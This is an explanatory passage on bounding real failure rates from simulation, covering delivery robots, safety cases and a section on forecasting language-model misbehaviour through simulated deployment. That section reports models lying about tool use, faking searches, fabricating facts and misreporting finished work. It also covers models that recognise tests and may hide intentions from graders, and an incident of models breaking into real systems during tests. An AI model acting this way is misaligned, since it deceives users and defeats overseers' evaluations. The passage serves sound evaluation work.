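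If the current robot fails once in 1,000 trips, collecting ten failures takes about 10,000 real trips, and those trips alone cap the failure rate at 0.17%. If the robot also fails on 0.1% of simulated trips, dividing that rate by 0.74 lowers the cap only to about 0.14%. The method helps much more when the company uses failures it already has. These usually come from older versions of the robot, so the company must also assume that s has not fallen since.

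Ordinary development can break that assumption. In the company's first 100 pairs, the robot failed on 12 real trips, and the simulator reproduced seven of those failures. The estimate of s is therefore 58%, with a lower 95% limit of about 32%. If the developers then fix every failure they can see in simulation, the seven reproduced failures disappear and the five missed ones remain. The new robot fails on about 5% of real trips but never in simulation, so its true s is zero. If the company divides the new simulated cap of three in a million by the old 32%, it will claim a failure rate of at most ten in a million, which is about 5,000 times too low.

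Even without this selection, *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) warns that small software changes can change a system's behaviour so much that knowledge from its predecessors no longer represents it. The best evidence for s is recent real failures that nobody has used to improve the robot or the simulator.

Engineers can also try to narrow down where the simulator could miss a failure. If it can miss failures only on trips past glass doors, which make up 1% of all trips, then 300 clean paired trials past glass doors cap q at 1% of 1%, or 0.01%. But it is hard to rule out misses everywhere else. Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of driving-system testing at several companies, said that simplified simulations may omit objects or effects that matter in real operation. If nobody thought to simulate an effect, it is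 probably also missing from the list of conditions to check.

### How many real failures simulators reproduce

Few studies have replayed enough real failures to estimate s. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) made an early attempt in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. They simulated 1,294 versions of one scene, in which a driverless car turns right while a pedestrian hesitates in the road. They counted a case as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian, which happened in 2% of the simulations. They then ran two unsafe and five safe cases on a test track in California, using a real car and a dummy.

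| Result in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5, including one collision |
| Safe | 15 | 1 near miss |

In the near miss, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. The researchers had rated this case only marginally safe beforehand, because similar cases failed in simulation. In two more runs of the same case, the car stayed at least 5.7 metres away, so a single paired trial could easily have missed the hazard.

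Five of the six unsafe runs (83%) came from cases that had failed in simulation. As an estimate of s, this is biased upward, because a third of the runs used such cases, which make up only 2% of the scene's variations. A rough correction, which the paper does not make, multiplies each unsafe rate by how often that type of case occurs. Cases that failed in simulation contribute 0.02 × 5/8, or 1.3%, and cases that passed contribute 0.98 × 1/15, or 6.5%, so s would be only about 16%. This is probably too low, because it depends on a single near miss and ten of the 15 runs on cases that passed in simulation used marginal ones. Still, a small failure rate among the many cases that pass in simulation can produce more failures than a high rate among the few that fail.

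*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta, 2026) describes a more recent experiment with more failures. The researchers tested a small wheeled robot that steers by camera, adding patches of noise to its images to make it leave its track. They tried 60 noise patterns on the real robot and compared each result with two simulations. The real robot failed in 86 of the 120 comparisons. Simulation reproduced 58 of those failures (67%), missed the other 28, and gave only three false alarms. The researchers conclude that simulation is useful for finding failures but can't show that a pattern is safe.

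Every test used a pattern designed to cause trouble, so the 67% is not an estimate of s for ordinary driving. The 86 comparisons cover only 43 real failures, each counted twice. The real track also had tighter turns than the simulated one and left the robot less room to recover, which may explain some of the misses.

Other simulators have done much worse. In two examples from *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations* (2024), a predictor based only on simulation found failures with 11% and 36% accuracy, compared with 89% and 100% for a method that also used a limited number of hardware runs. Engineers therefore can't take a typical value of s from the literature.

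### Importance sampling

When failures are rare in simulation too, most simulated trips reveal little about them. Importance sampling simulates dangerous trips more often, then weights each outcome by the trip's frequency in the field divided by its frequency in simulation, as weighted conformal prediction does. If icy trips make up 1% of orders and half of the simulations, each icy failure counts as 0.01/0.5, or 0.02 of a failure. The average of the weighted outcomes is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate the simulator would give with the field's mix of trips.

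Weighted outcomes are no longer just 0 or 1, so the exact binomial bound doesn't apply to them. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, prove a bound that holds for any number N of simulations. With confidence 1 − β, the simulated failure rate is at most

m + √(2V ln(2/β) / N) + 7W ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1))

where m is the average weighted outcome, V is the variance of the weighted outcomes and W is the largest possible weight. A case that the engineers almost never simulate could have an enormous weight, so Dietrich and colleagues draw a fixed share of the simulations from the ordinary field distribution. If that share is 85%, no weight can exceed 1/0.85, or about 1.18.

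They tested the method on a simulated quadrotor that had to stay within a range of heights. With a million simulations and 99.9999% confidence, importance sampling gave an upper bound of 1.38% on the failure rate, compared with 1.43% from ordinary sampling. The true rate in the simulator was about 1.37%, so importance sampling removed most of the gap between the bound and the true rate. In a second example, with a braking car, the gap was roughly inversely proportional to the number of simulations, whereas with ordinary sampling it was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of that number.

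The bound is less useful for the rarest failures. At 95% confidence, its last term alone is at least 8.6/N, while N simulations from the ordinary distribution without a failure cap the failure rate at 3/N. The method therefore works best when ordinary simulation produces some failures but too few for a precise estimate.

Importance sampling also improves only the estimate of the simulated failure rate. The delivery company's million simulations contribute 0.0003 percentage points to its 1% cap, and nearly all the rest comes from q. Searching the simulator for dangerous trips doesn't reduce q, because the failures it misses are on trips that it shows as safe. If the company has good evidence for s, however, halving the cap on the simulated failure rate also halves the cap on the real one.

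### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers usually know more about a system than its test record shows. They may have verified its emergency brake, for example, or operated similar machines for years. Bayesian inference can include this knowledge through a prior, a probability distribution assigned to the failure rate before testing. But when tests produce no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior's exact shape, which is hard to justify.

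Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. Engineers state one belief, such as "we are 90% sure that the failure rate is at most ε". The method then considers every prior that fits this belief and reports the lowest confidence that any of them gives. Zhao, Salako and colleagues prove that in the worst case the failure rate is either ε or just above the cap p that the engineers want to show. With an initial belief of θ and n clean trials, the confidence that the rate is at most p is

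θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Suppose the delivery company is 90% sure that its robot fails on at most one trip in 10,000. After 300 real trips without a failure, the company can be 95% sure that the failure rate is at most about 0.26%, instead of the 0.99% it would get without a prior belief. If it is only 10% sure at the start, the bound is about 1.7%, which is worse than using no prior. In the fatality example, an initial belief of 90% that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers reduces the miles needed from 275 million to 69 million, while an initial belief of 10% raises them to 476 million.

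This 95% is a degree of belief, not the success rate of a procedure over many repetitions. Most of it comes from the initial 90%, so the company needs good evidence for that initial belief. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest several sources, including verification of simple safety subsystems, the record of similar systems, and simulation. If the company bases its belief on its million clean simulations, it is assuming that the simulator reproduces most real failures, and it still has to defend that assumption.

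No number of failure-free trials can support a bound below ε on the failure rate, because the engineers' stated belief contains no information about how far below ε the rate is. If they state only an upper limit, one real failure reduces their worst-case confidence to zero, so they also have to justify a lower limit on the failure rate.

The method requires many more tests when prior beliefs are weak. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculate how many failure-free tests would show a 99% chance that a program handles its next 46 tasks correctly. A uniform prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely, requires 4,602 tests. When engineers state only a few beliefs that fit the uniform prior, the conservative method requires 46,861. Salako and Muhammad also warn that even small departures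 from independence between trials can change the results significantly.

The method can carry evidence from an old version to a new one, but engineers must be very confident that the new version is no worse. Suppose the old car in the fatality example has driven its 69 million clean miles. Zhao, Salako and colleagues find that if the engineers are 99% confident, the new version needs another 19 million. If they are 80% confident, it needs 170 million, more than the old version needed from scratch. This happens because the engineers' only stated belief about the new version is how it compares with the old one.

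Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, add a direct belief about the new conditions. In their example, an unchanged car moves from winter to summer driving. The assessors are 80% sure that its failure rate is at most one in 10,000 in each season, and 90% sure that summer is no worse than winter. 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios then replace about 120 summer ones.

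Conservative inference also depends on what the test records contain. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study monitors that can either intervene needlessly or fail to intervene in a dangerous situation. If the log doesn't distinguish these two failures, the resulting claims can be dangerously optimistic even when assessors try to use the data conservatively. The delivery company should record missed hazards and false alarms separately for every paired trial, because a single count of disagreements can include false alarms, which loosen the cap on q.

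## Forecast a language model's misbehaviour from simulated deployment

Most kinds of misbehaviour by a deployed language model are also rare. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 shortly after its release in March 2026, and none appeared in more than about one in 300 replies. But replaying a text conversation is much cheaper than driving a robot down a street, and a company that already runs a chatbot has a large record of what its users ask, so it can test an unreleased model on hundreds of thousands of realistic cases.

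### Replay old conversations with the new model

OpenAI's method, called deployment simulation, has five steps.

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the instructions for a grader, which is another language model that labels each reply. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
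5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The method simulates one reply per conversation, so it doesn't show how users would react to the new model over several turns. In preliminary tests, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The 20 categories include disallowed content, such as harassment, and misaligned conduct, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hasn't done. The researchers left out conversations that came from business accounts, had file attachments, or came from users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, so the forecasts don't cover those conversations.

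The researchers made the forecasts for earlier models in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before release, then improved the simulation and froze new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. This kept them from fitting the forecasts to the outcomes, but they made the revised forecasts after OpenAI had released the model. They also corrected two mistakes after seeing the outcomes, and both corrections made the competing forecasts look better.

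### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared deployment simulation with OpenAI's challenging prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The challenging prompts cover only disallowed content. In 13 cases within those categories, the real rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Deployment simulation correctly forecast the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and challenging prompts forecast seven (54%).

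Deployment simulation's advantage is less impressive in detail. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were for extremism, where those prompts showed no change between models and so gave no direction. On the other ten changes, deployment simulation was right nine times and challenging prompts seven. No one can know before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5, and over all 27 changes, deployment simulation was right 20 times (74%) and challenging prompts 16 times (59%).

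The table gives some of the rates for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies, with the real rates for its predecessor, GPT-5.2. "Calculator hacking" means using the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
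| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast that lying about tools would triple was almost exactly right. The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low and showed a decrease, but the behaviour became three times as common.

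Across 60 pairs of category and release, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But the rates range from about 1 to more than 300 per 100,000, so a forecast that only separates common behaviours from rare ones can also have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for deployment simulation and 0.87 for assuming no change from GPT-5.2's rates. Both methods have a median error of a factor of about 1.5.

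Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that deployment simulation would forecast better than assuming unchanged rates, but the data did not support it (p = 0.66). Deployment simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours but no better on average. The test penalised each forecast by how improbable it made the observed count, so errors on common behaviours weighed most. The bad forecast for fabricated facts outweighed a net advantage on the other 19 behaviours, so the result is too fragile to show that the method adds nothing. Deployment simulation was closer for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it would be most useful, but for only three of the nine that were more stable.

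### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the replay environment differs from the live product, or because users start different conversations with the new model. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues waited for GPT-5.4's release and then replayed GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations. Here the model and the conversations are the same on both sides, so any difference from the real rate must come from the environment or from chance. The whole error is then a product of two ratios:

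forecast / real rate = (forecast / own-conversation replay rate) × (own-conversation replay rate / real rate)

The first ratio on the right measures the effect of using GPT-5.2's conversations instead of GPT-5.4's, and the second measures the effect of the environment. If one is above 1 and the other below, they partly cancel, so a forecast may be accurate despite two errors.

With a perfect environment, the worst remaining forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for at least a factor of eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the simulation generated replies with different software from the live product, a mismatch they have since fixed.

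OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a median environment error of only 1.2 in a later version of the simulation, but that figure is for disallowed content, whereas calculator hacking depends on a tool. The card also compares the new model's simulated rate with the old model's simulated rate instead of its real one. The ratio of the two simulated rates is still correct if the environment halves both, but not if it suppresses a behaviour in only one of the models.

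Errors caused by changes in the conversations were smaller but are harder to fix. Misbehaviour rates drift from week to week even without a new release. For the typical category, Williams and colleagues found more variation within one model's deployment than between successive models, though updates to the models' standing instructions may explain some of it. They suggest replaying only the most recent conversations.

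Outside auditors have to use much older conversations, such as those in WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to share their chats in return for free access to ChatGPT. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that 95% of forecasts from WildChat were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely tied to agents, which use tools and carry out long tasks. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, so it contains few situations in which these kinds of misbehaviour could occur.

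### Simulated tools for agents

An agent's next step may depend on a file it has just edited or a server that has just failed to respond. Replaying the conversation alone does not recreate the file or the server, and running the agent on live systems would be too dangerous. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the response to each tool call. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees.

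To measure realism, they gave a third model the start of a session and two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. At first, the simulated ending fooled it only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the tool simulator more to work with:

- the original session, so that an identical call could get an identical result
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
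- a database of past tool calls and responses
- read-only access to network services

With all four, the simulated ending won 49.5% of the time, and 50% would mean that the discriminator was guessing.

This is a strong result for realism but weak evidence about rare misbehaviour. Even if no discriminator could beat this one's 50.5% accuracy, that would only limit the total variation distance between real and simulated endings to at most 0.01. The rate of any behaviour could still differ by up to one percentage point, or 1,000 per 100,000 sessions, which is three times the highest rate in the table. A better discriminator might also detect differences that this one missed.

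Comparing simulated and real misbehaviour rates is more direct. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), replaying GPT-5.4 on its own coding sessions gave rates just about within the error bars of the real ones. OpenAI has kept using the method for agents. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which GPT-6 Astra triggered roughly half as many high-severity flags as GPT-5.6.

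### Errors in the grader

Step 5 compares two rates from the same grader, so it can't reveal most of the grader's own mistakes. The rate that a grader reports is

true rate × share of bad replies it flags + (1 − true rate) × share of harmless replies it flags

Suppose 10 replies in 100,000 are bad, and the grader flags 90% of them along with 0.02% of the harmless ones. It will flag about 29 per 100,000, nearly three times the true rate. The forecast could match the rate measured after release, and both would still be wrong. OpenAI warns in the GPT-5.6 card that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviours.

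People can check for false alarms by reading a random sample of the flagged replies. Missed cases are much harder to find. If people read 3,000 unflagged replies and find nothing wrong, the 95% upper bound on the rate of missed cases is still about 100 per 100,000, ten times the true rate in this example.

For misaligned conduct, the grader also reads the tested model's private reasoning, because a reply that hides uncertainty can look the same as a reply from a model that was certain. When Sheahan and Carroll withheld the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misalignment categories rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. Williams and colleagues expect this problem to grow if future models reason less legibly or learn to obscure their intentions. The grader would then miss the same cases before and after release.

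### From a forecast to a bound

Deployment simulation produces forecasts with no coverage guarantee, and a bound computed by treating the simulated replies as real data can be far too low. For calculator hacking, the forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 corresponds to about three cases in 200,000 replies. The usual 95% upper bound from such a count is about 4 per 100,000, but the real rate was 35 per 100,000.

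We could set a margin from past errors, measured for each of the 20 behaviours as GPT-5.4's real rate divided by the forecast. The largest ratio is about 21, for calculator hacking, and the second largest is about 3.5, for extremism. With 20 ratios and a 90% target, split conformal prediction uses the second largest, so the cap on the real rate would be about 3.5 times the forecast. With a 95% target, it uses the largest, so the cap would be about 21 times the forecast.

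These caps would be valid for another behaviour of the same model if its ratio were exchangeable with the other 20. But a safety team needs a cap for the next model, and all 20 ratios come from one release and one version of the simulation. One score from each release would be better, such as the largest ratio over all behaviours. A 90% cap would then require at least nine past releases exchangeable with the next one. OpenAI has far fewer, and improving the simulation can make earlier releases unusable for this purpose. OpenAI could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because the simulation had changed too much in the meantime.

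A company could instead use real data by first releasing the model to a small random group of users and grading a random sample of its replies. If graders found no misbehaviour in 6,000 replies, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of 0.05% on the rate with 95% confidence, ignoring grader error. However, this would expose some users to the model before the company had a bound.

Williams and colleagues do give a confidence level for one claim, but it is based on real conversations. From about 700,000 of them, they concluded with 95% confidence that GPT-5.4 had no new kind of misalignment more common than about one reply in 35,000. This assumes that there are at most ten new kinds and that their audit finds any kind that occurs at least ten times. The evidence for the second assumption is limited. The same sort of audit would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that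 behaviour was fairly common.

Replaying conversations can't help much with rarer behaviour. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and it still relies on adversarial testing for rare, severe failures.

### When the model recognises a test

Unlike a robot, a language model may behave differently because it recognises a test. Let a be its rate of misbehaviour when it does so and b its rate otherwise. If it takes a share t of test cases for tests, and a share u of real cases, and the cases are otherwise alike, then

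real rate − test rate = (t − u) × (b − a)

The gap disappears if the model behaves the same whether or not it takes a conversation for a test, or if it mistakes real conversations for tests as often as it recognises tests.

Williams and colleagues estimated how recognisable different cases are by having a separate copy of GPT-5.2 judge whether each complete conversation was a test. It labelled 98.9–100% of ordinary evaluations as tests, along with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated deployment conversations. If these figures are used for t and u, an ordinary evaluation would show almost the full difference between b and a, and simulated deployment would show almost none of it. The copy often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Its mistakes on real conversations mostly involved users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

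A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, so the researchers also searched the model's reasoning for remarks about being under evaluation. These appeared in 1.2–26.8% of cases in alignment evaluations and in 0.018% of real conversations. The rate in simulated deployment was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real conversations.

These averages are reassuring about ordinary conversations, but they are weaker evidence about the few in which a model could do serious harm, which may look more like tests. OpenAI added in a correction to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider that absence alongside the findings on test recognition.

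A model can also treat a real environment as a test. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation but had mistakenly left them connected to the internet. Anthropic first attributed the break-ins to a sincere belief that the targets were simulated, but it now concludes that the models' reasoning was biased against considerable evidence that the targets were real. Its pre-release testing had not revealed misalignment this severe, and it calls building representative alignment evaluations an open research problem.

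### Simulated users and real people

Developers of a new customer-service agent often have no recorded conversations to replay, so they ask a language model to play the customer. Two studies compared these simulated users with people on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests such as returning an order or changing a flight.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators work through the same 165 tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, succeeding in up to 77.8% of conversations. Simulated users tended to give all the necessary details at once and to cooperate politely when the agent made mistakes, which made its job easier. The agent did worse with four models trained specifically to imitate people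 than it did with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complex instructions rather than to greater realism.

The researchers also combined six measures of likeness to people into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. But the index is a poor guide to the error in a success rate, because four of its six parts describe how users talk. About 49% of GPT-4o's messages contained polite phrases, compared with 15% of people's, and only 1% were three words or shorter, compared with 29% of people's. Yet when tasks were grouped by difficulty, the agent's success rate with GPT-4o as the user differed from its rate with people by an average of 9.6 percentage points, close to the 8.1 points between separate groups of people. GPT-5.1 scored higher than GPT-4o on the index, but its average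 difference was 17.2 points.

Making a simulator sound more human can make it less accurate. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. Its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people, but the average difference in success rates rose from 18 to 29 percentage points.

A bound also depends on how success is defined. τ-bench checks whether the agent left the database in the expected state. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, so a bound on failures by one measure would not bound failures by the other.

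*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent's success with simulated users and with people. It used 18 retail tasks, three at each of six simulated success rates from 0% to 100%, measured over five runs per task, so the average simulated rate was 50%. The average with participants in the United States was close, at 45.2%, but the errors at individual levels were larger and ran in both directions. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks where it had never succeeded with the simulated user, and with only 39.0% on tasks where its simulated rate was 60%. The size of the error averaged 15.1 points across the six levels.

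Some of the error at the extremes probably comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. A task with a true simulated success rate of 20% has a 33% chance of failing all five runs, so some of the "0%" tasks likely had true success rates above zero. This can't explain the 21-point shortfall at the 60% level.

The errors also differed between groups of people. For speakers of Standard American English, the success rate was 50.6%, almost exactly the simulated rate. For speakers of African American Vernacular English it was 39.4%, and among those aged 55 and over it was 33.4%, although that group had only 22 participants. A company that relied on the simulated rate would overstate the agent's success for these customers by 11 to 17 percentage points. Changing only the model that played the customer also moved the agent's success rate, from 67.0% to 75.9% on all 115 retail tasks.

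### Correct simulated users with human sessions

Prediction-powered inference can correct these errors if the company draws, say, 200 requests at random and has both a person and the simulator make each one. Suppose the agent succeeds with 64% of the people and in 77% of the paired simulations. The correction subtracts this 13-point difference from the success rate in 10,000 further simulations, lowering it from 78% to 65%.

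The simulations may add little precision to the 200 human sessions. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, the human success rate was 30.8% on tasks with a simulated rate of 0%, and only 39.0% on tasks with a simulated rate of 60%. If simulated outcomes predict human ones this weakly in general, the company would do better to give the simulations a low weight or rely on the human sessions alone. The company also needs a separate correction for each group of customers.

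Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers each domain and includes easy and hard cases. This is a sensible way to check a ranking of agents, but to estimate a rate, the company also has to weight those tasks by how often they occur in the field.

Paid participants also only stand in for customers, because they act out a need that someone else has written down. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with paid participants and 45 with simulated users. They blamed the user alone for 62% of the failures with participants and 40% of those with simulated users. Some of the participants had misunderstood their instructions or only partly followed them. Real customers have no such instructions to misread, so a correction based on role-play could make the agent look worse than it is.

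Live trials avoid this problem. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank, a bank with a large chat-support service in Brazil, uses simulated customers only to decide which versions of an agent to try on real ones, not to estimate real rates. The paper compares 1,000 real and 250 simulated conversations for each of four earlier versions and finds a high correlation between the versions' real and simulated scores. Four versions are too few to show much, since even a random order would match the real one one time in 24. The bank screened 29 model configurations in more than 16,000 simulated conversations, then tested the chosen model on customers. The share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a human rose by 8.82 percentage points.

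## Write and judge the representativeness claim

Anyone who relies on a bound, such as a regulator, an insurer or a town council, needs to be able to check it. Engineers usually present the bound in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, build such a case from claims, evidence and arguments linking the two. They start with a safety target for the whole system, such as being at least as safe as a person doing the same job. They then use hazard analysis to divide this target into limits for individual components, for example a cap on an image classifier's error rate. The evidence for that cap depends on the operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use.

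The safety case should list the bound and the representativeness claim separately, so that readers don't assume the 95% confidence also applies to how well the simulator represents the field.

### Evidence for each part of the claim

| Part of the claim | Evidence for it | Finding that defeats it | Event that reopens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases occur as often as in the field | A random draw from expected cases, later compared with actual use | A kind of case is common in the field but rare or missing in the tests | New region, season or group of users |
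| The system responds as it would in the field | Paired trials with the current system and simulator | The gap is larger than the bound allows | New software, new sensor or simulator update |
| Outcomes are scored as they would be in the field | Two people score the same real cases separately, and a sensor log confirms their scores | Scorers miss failures or apply a different rule | New grader or new definition of failure |
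| These conditions keep holding | A monitoring plan with sample sizes, an alarm level and an expiry date | Field failures reach the alarm level | Any event above, or the expiry date |

How much each part matters depends on the method. A poor simulator can invalidate a threshold calibrated only in simulation but not a PPI bound, whereas changing the robot after the trials can invalidate both.

Some changes require much more work than others. After a simulator update, the delivery company's 100 street results are still valid. It only has to rerun its simulations, including the 100 paired ones, provided nobody used the street results to make the update. New driving software makes the street results out of date, so the company has to drive again. A new town requires a new random draw of trips, even if the robot and the simulator stay the same.

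When failures are rare, paired trials reveal little about the simulator. Zhao and colleagues therefore want safety cases to combine test results with evidence that the simulator's physical models are appropriate and that its developers worked to a high standard. They leave the method for combining the two to future work.

### The delivery robot's argument, written badly and well

Suppose the town council will allow a pilot, with an employee walking beside each robot, if the company shows with 95% confidence that the robot fails on at most 18% of trips. A bad argument might read:

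> We validated the robot in a high-fidelity simulator. It failed on only 8% of 10,000 trips, far below the limit of 18%.

"High-fidelity" could refer to the simulator's graphics, its physics or how closely its failures match those on the street, and the company calls the simulator "validated" without saying what it was compared with. The 8% failure rate comes from the simulator, and the company leaves out the 100 street trips, on which the robot failed 12 times. The company also gives no confidence level, software version or operating conditions, so the council can't tell what finding would prove the claim wrong.

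A better argument might read:

> With at least 95% confidence, a robot running software version 1.4 fails on at most 17.6% of delivery trips in this town from March to May, in daylight and without snow or ice. We drew 10,100 trips at random from the orders we expect under those conditions, then chose 100 of these at random and drove all 100 on the street. We have not changed the robot's software, the simulator or the method for computing the bound since before the first street trip. The robot failed on 12 of the 100 street trips and on nine of the same trips in simulation. It failed on 8% of the other 10,000 simulated trips. The real failure rate exceeds the simulated rate by at most 8.9 percentage points, with 95.5% confidence, and the simulated rate is at most 8.7%, with 99.5% confidence. Adding the two gives 17.6%, and the chances of error add up to 5%. Two employees separately checked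 the film of every street trip for contacts, using the simulator's definition of failure, and compared their results with the robot's bumper log. We assume that actual orders will resemble the expected ones, that trips are independent, and that our employees missed no contacts. The 95% does not account for the chance that these assumptions are wrong. The claim expires on 31 May, or earlier if we change the software, the sensors, the simulator or the service area.

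The council can now see that the cap is only 0.4 percentage points below the limit, and that a single missed contact on the street would push it above 18%. If 2% of trips moved from ordinary streets to streets where the robot's failure rate is 20 points higher, the true rate would rise by 0.4 points, which is the whole margin. The council could reasonably ask for more street trips even though the company has met the formal requirement.

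The street trips alone give a cap of 18.7%, so the company meets the limit only because of its simulations. It is therefore important that the company chose the PPI bound before it saw the results.

### Keep each test inside the simulator's validity domain

A simulator that works well on dry pavement may be inaccurate on wet pavement. *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups* (Braun, Steimle and colleagues, 2024) defines a simulation model's validity domain as the operating conditions under which it is sufficiently valid. A simulator combines several models, each with its own domain, and experts can't check thousands of test cases by hand, so the paper proposes having software check them using contracts.

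A contract has an assumption A, which lists the permitted conditions, and a guarantee G, which limits the model's error under those conditions. For the delivery robot, the wheel model's contract might assume no ice and a slope of at most 8%, and guarantee the robot's position to within 5 centimetres. The camera model's contract might assume daylight and at most 4 millimetres of rain per hour, and guarantee the distance to an obstacle to within 10 centimetres.

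Each test case also has a contract, which states its conditions and the accuracy that its verdict requires. The software combines the models' contracts and accepts the simulator for that test if

A_test ⊆ A_sim and G_sim ⊆ G_test

The simulator is good enough for a test if its assumption allows every condition in the test and its guarantee is at least as strict as the test requires. Suppose a daylight trip has a 6% slope and 2 millimetres of rain per hour, and its verdict requires an accuracy of 20 centimetres. The simulator is good enough for this trip because the two errors add up to at most 15 centimetres. With 6 millimetres of rain per hour, the trip is outside the camera model's domain and the software rejects it.

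If no available model is good enough, the same algebra gives the contract a new model would have to satisfy. If several are good enough, engineers can use the one that needs the least computation. Braun and colleagues also generate monitors from the contracts to check the recorded variables during or after each run. These would detect if the robot swerved onto a steeper slope than the test specified.

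Braun and colleagues have not yet tested the concept on real simulation projects. Contracts can include only the conditions somebody thought to list. The method also assumes that connecting the models creates no new errors, which is not always true. Components with random behaviour, such as machine-learning models, would need a different kind of contract.

A contract limits the error in a run, not the failure rate. The company could get a cautious failure count by including every simulated trip on which the robot comes within 15 centimetres of an obstacle. If the guarantees hold throughout each trip, this count includes every trip that would end in a real contact.

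This still leaves the trips outside the domain. If they make up 4% of orders and the company has no other evidence about them, it can't claim a failure rate below 4%, even if the robot never fails inside the domain. The company can either test those trips on the street, or keep the robot indoors in such conditions and narrow the claim.

### What authorities require of simulation evidence

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers the approval of automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles. It includes a credibility assessment for virtual toolchains, the simulation tools that support a manufacturer's safety evidence. The assessment defines the envelope within which the manufacturer may use the toolchain, much like a validity domain.

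The manufacturer has to write a simulation handbook. It covers the toolchain's versions, assumptions and known limitations, the training of the people who use it, and the data used to tune and validate it. It must also show which inputs affect the results most and how uncertain the results are.

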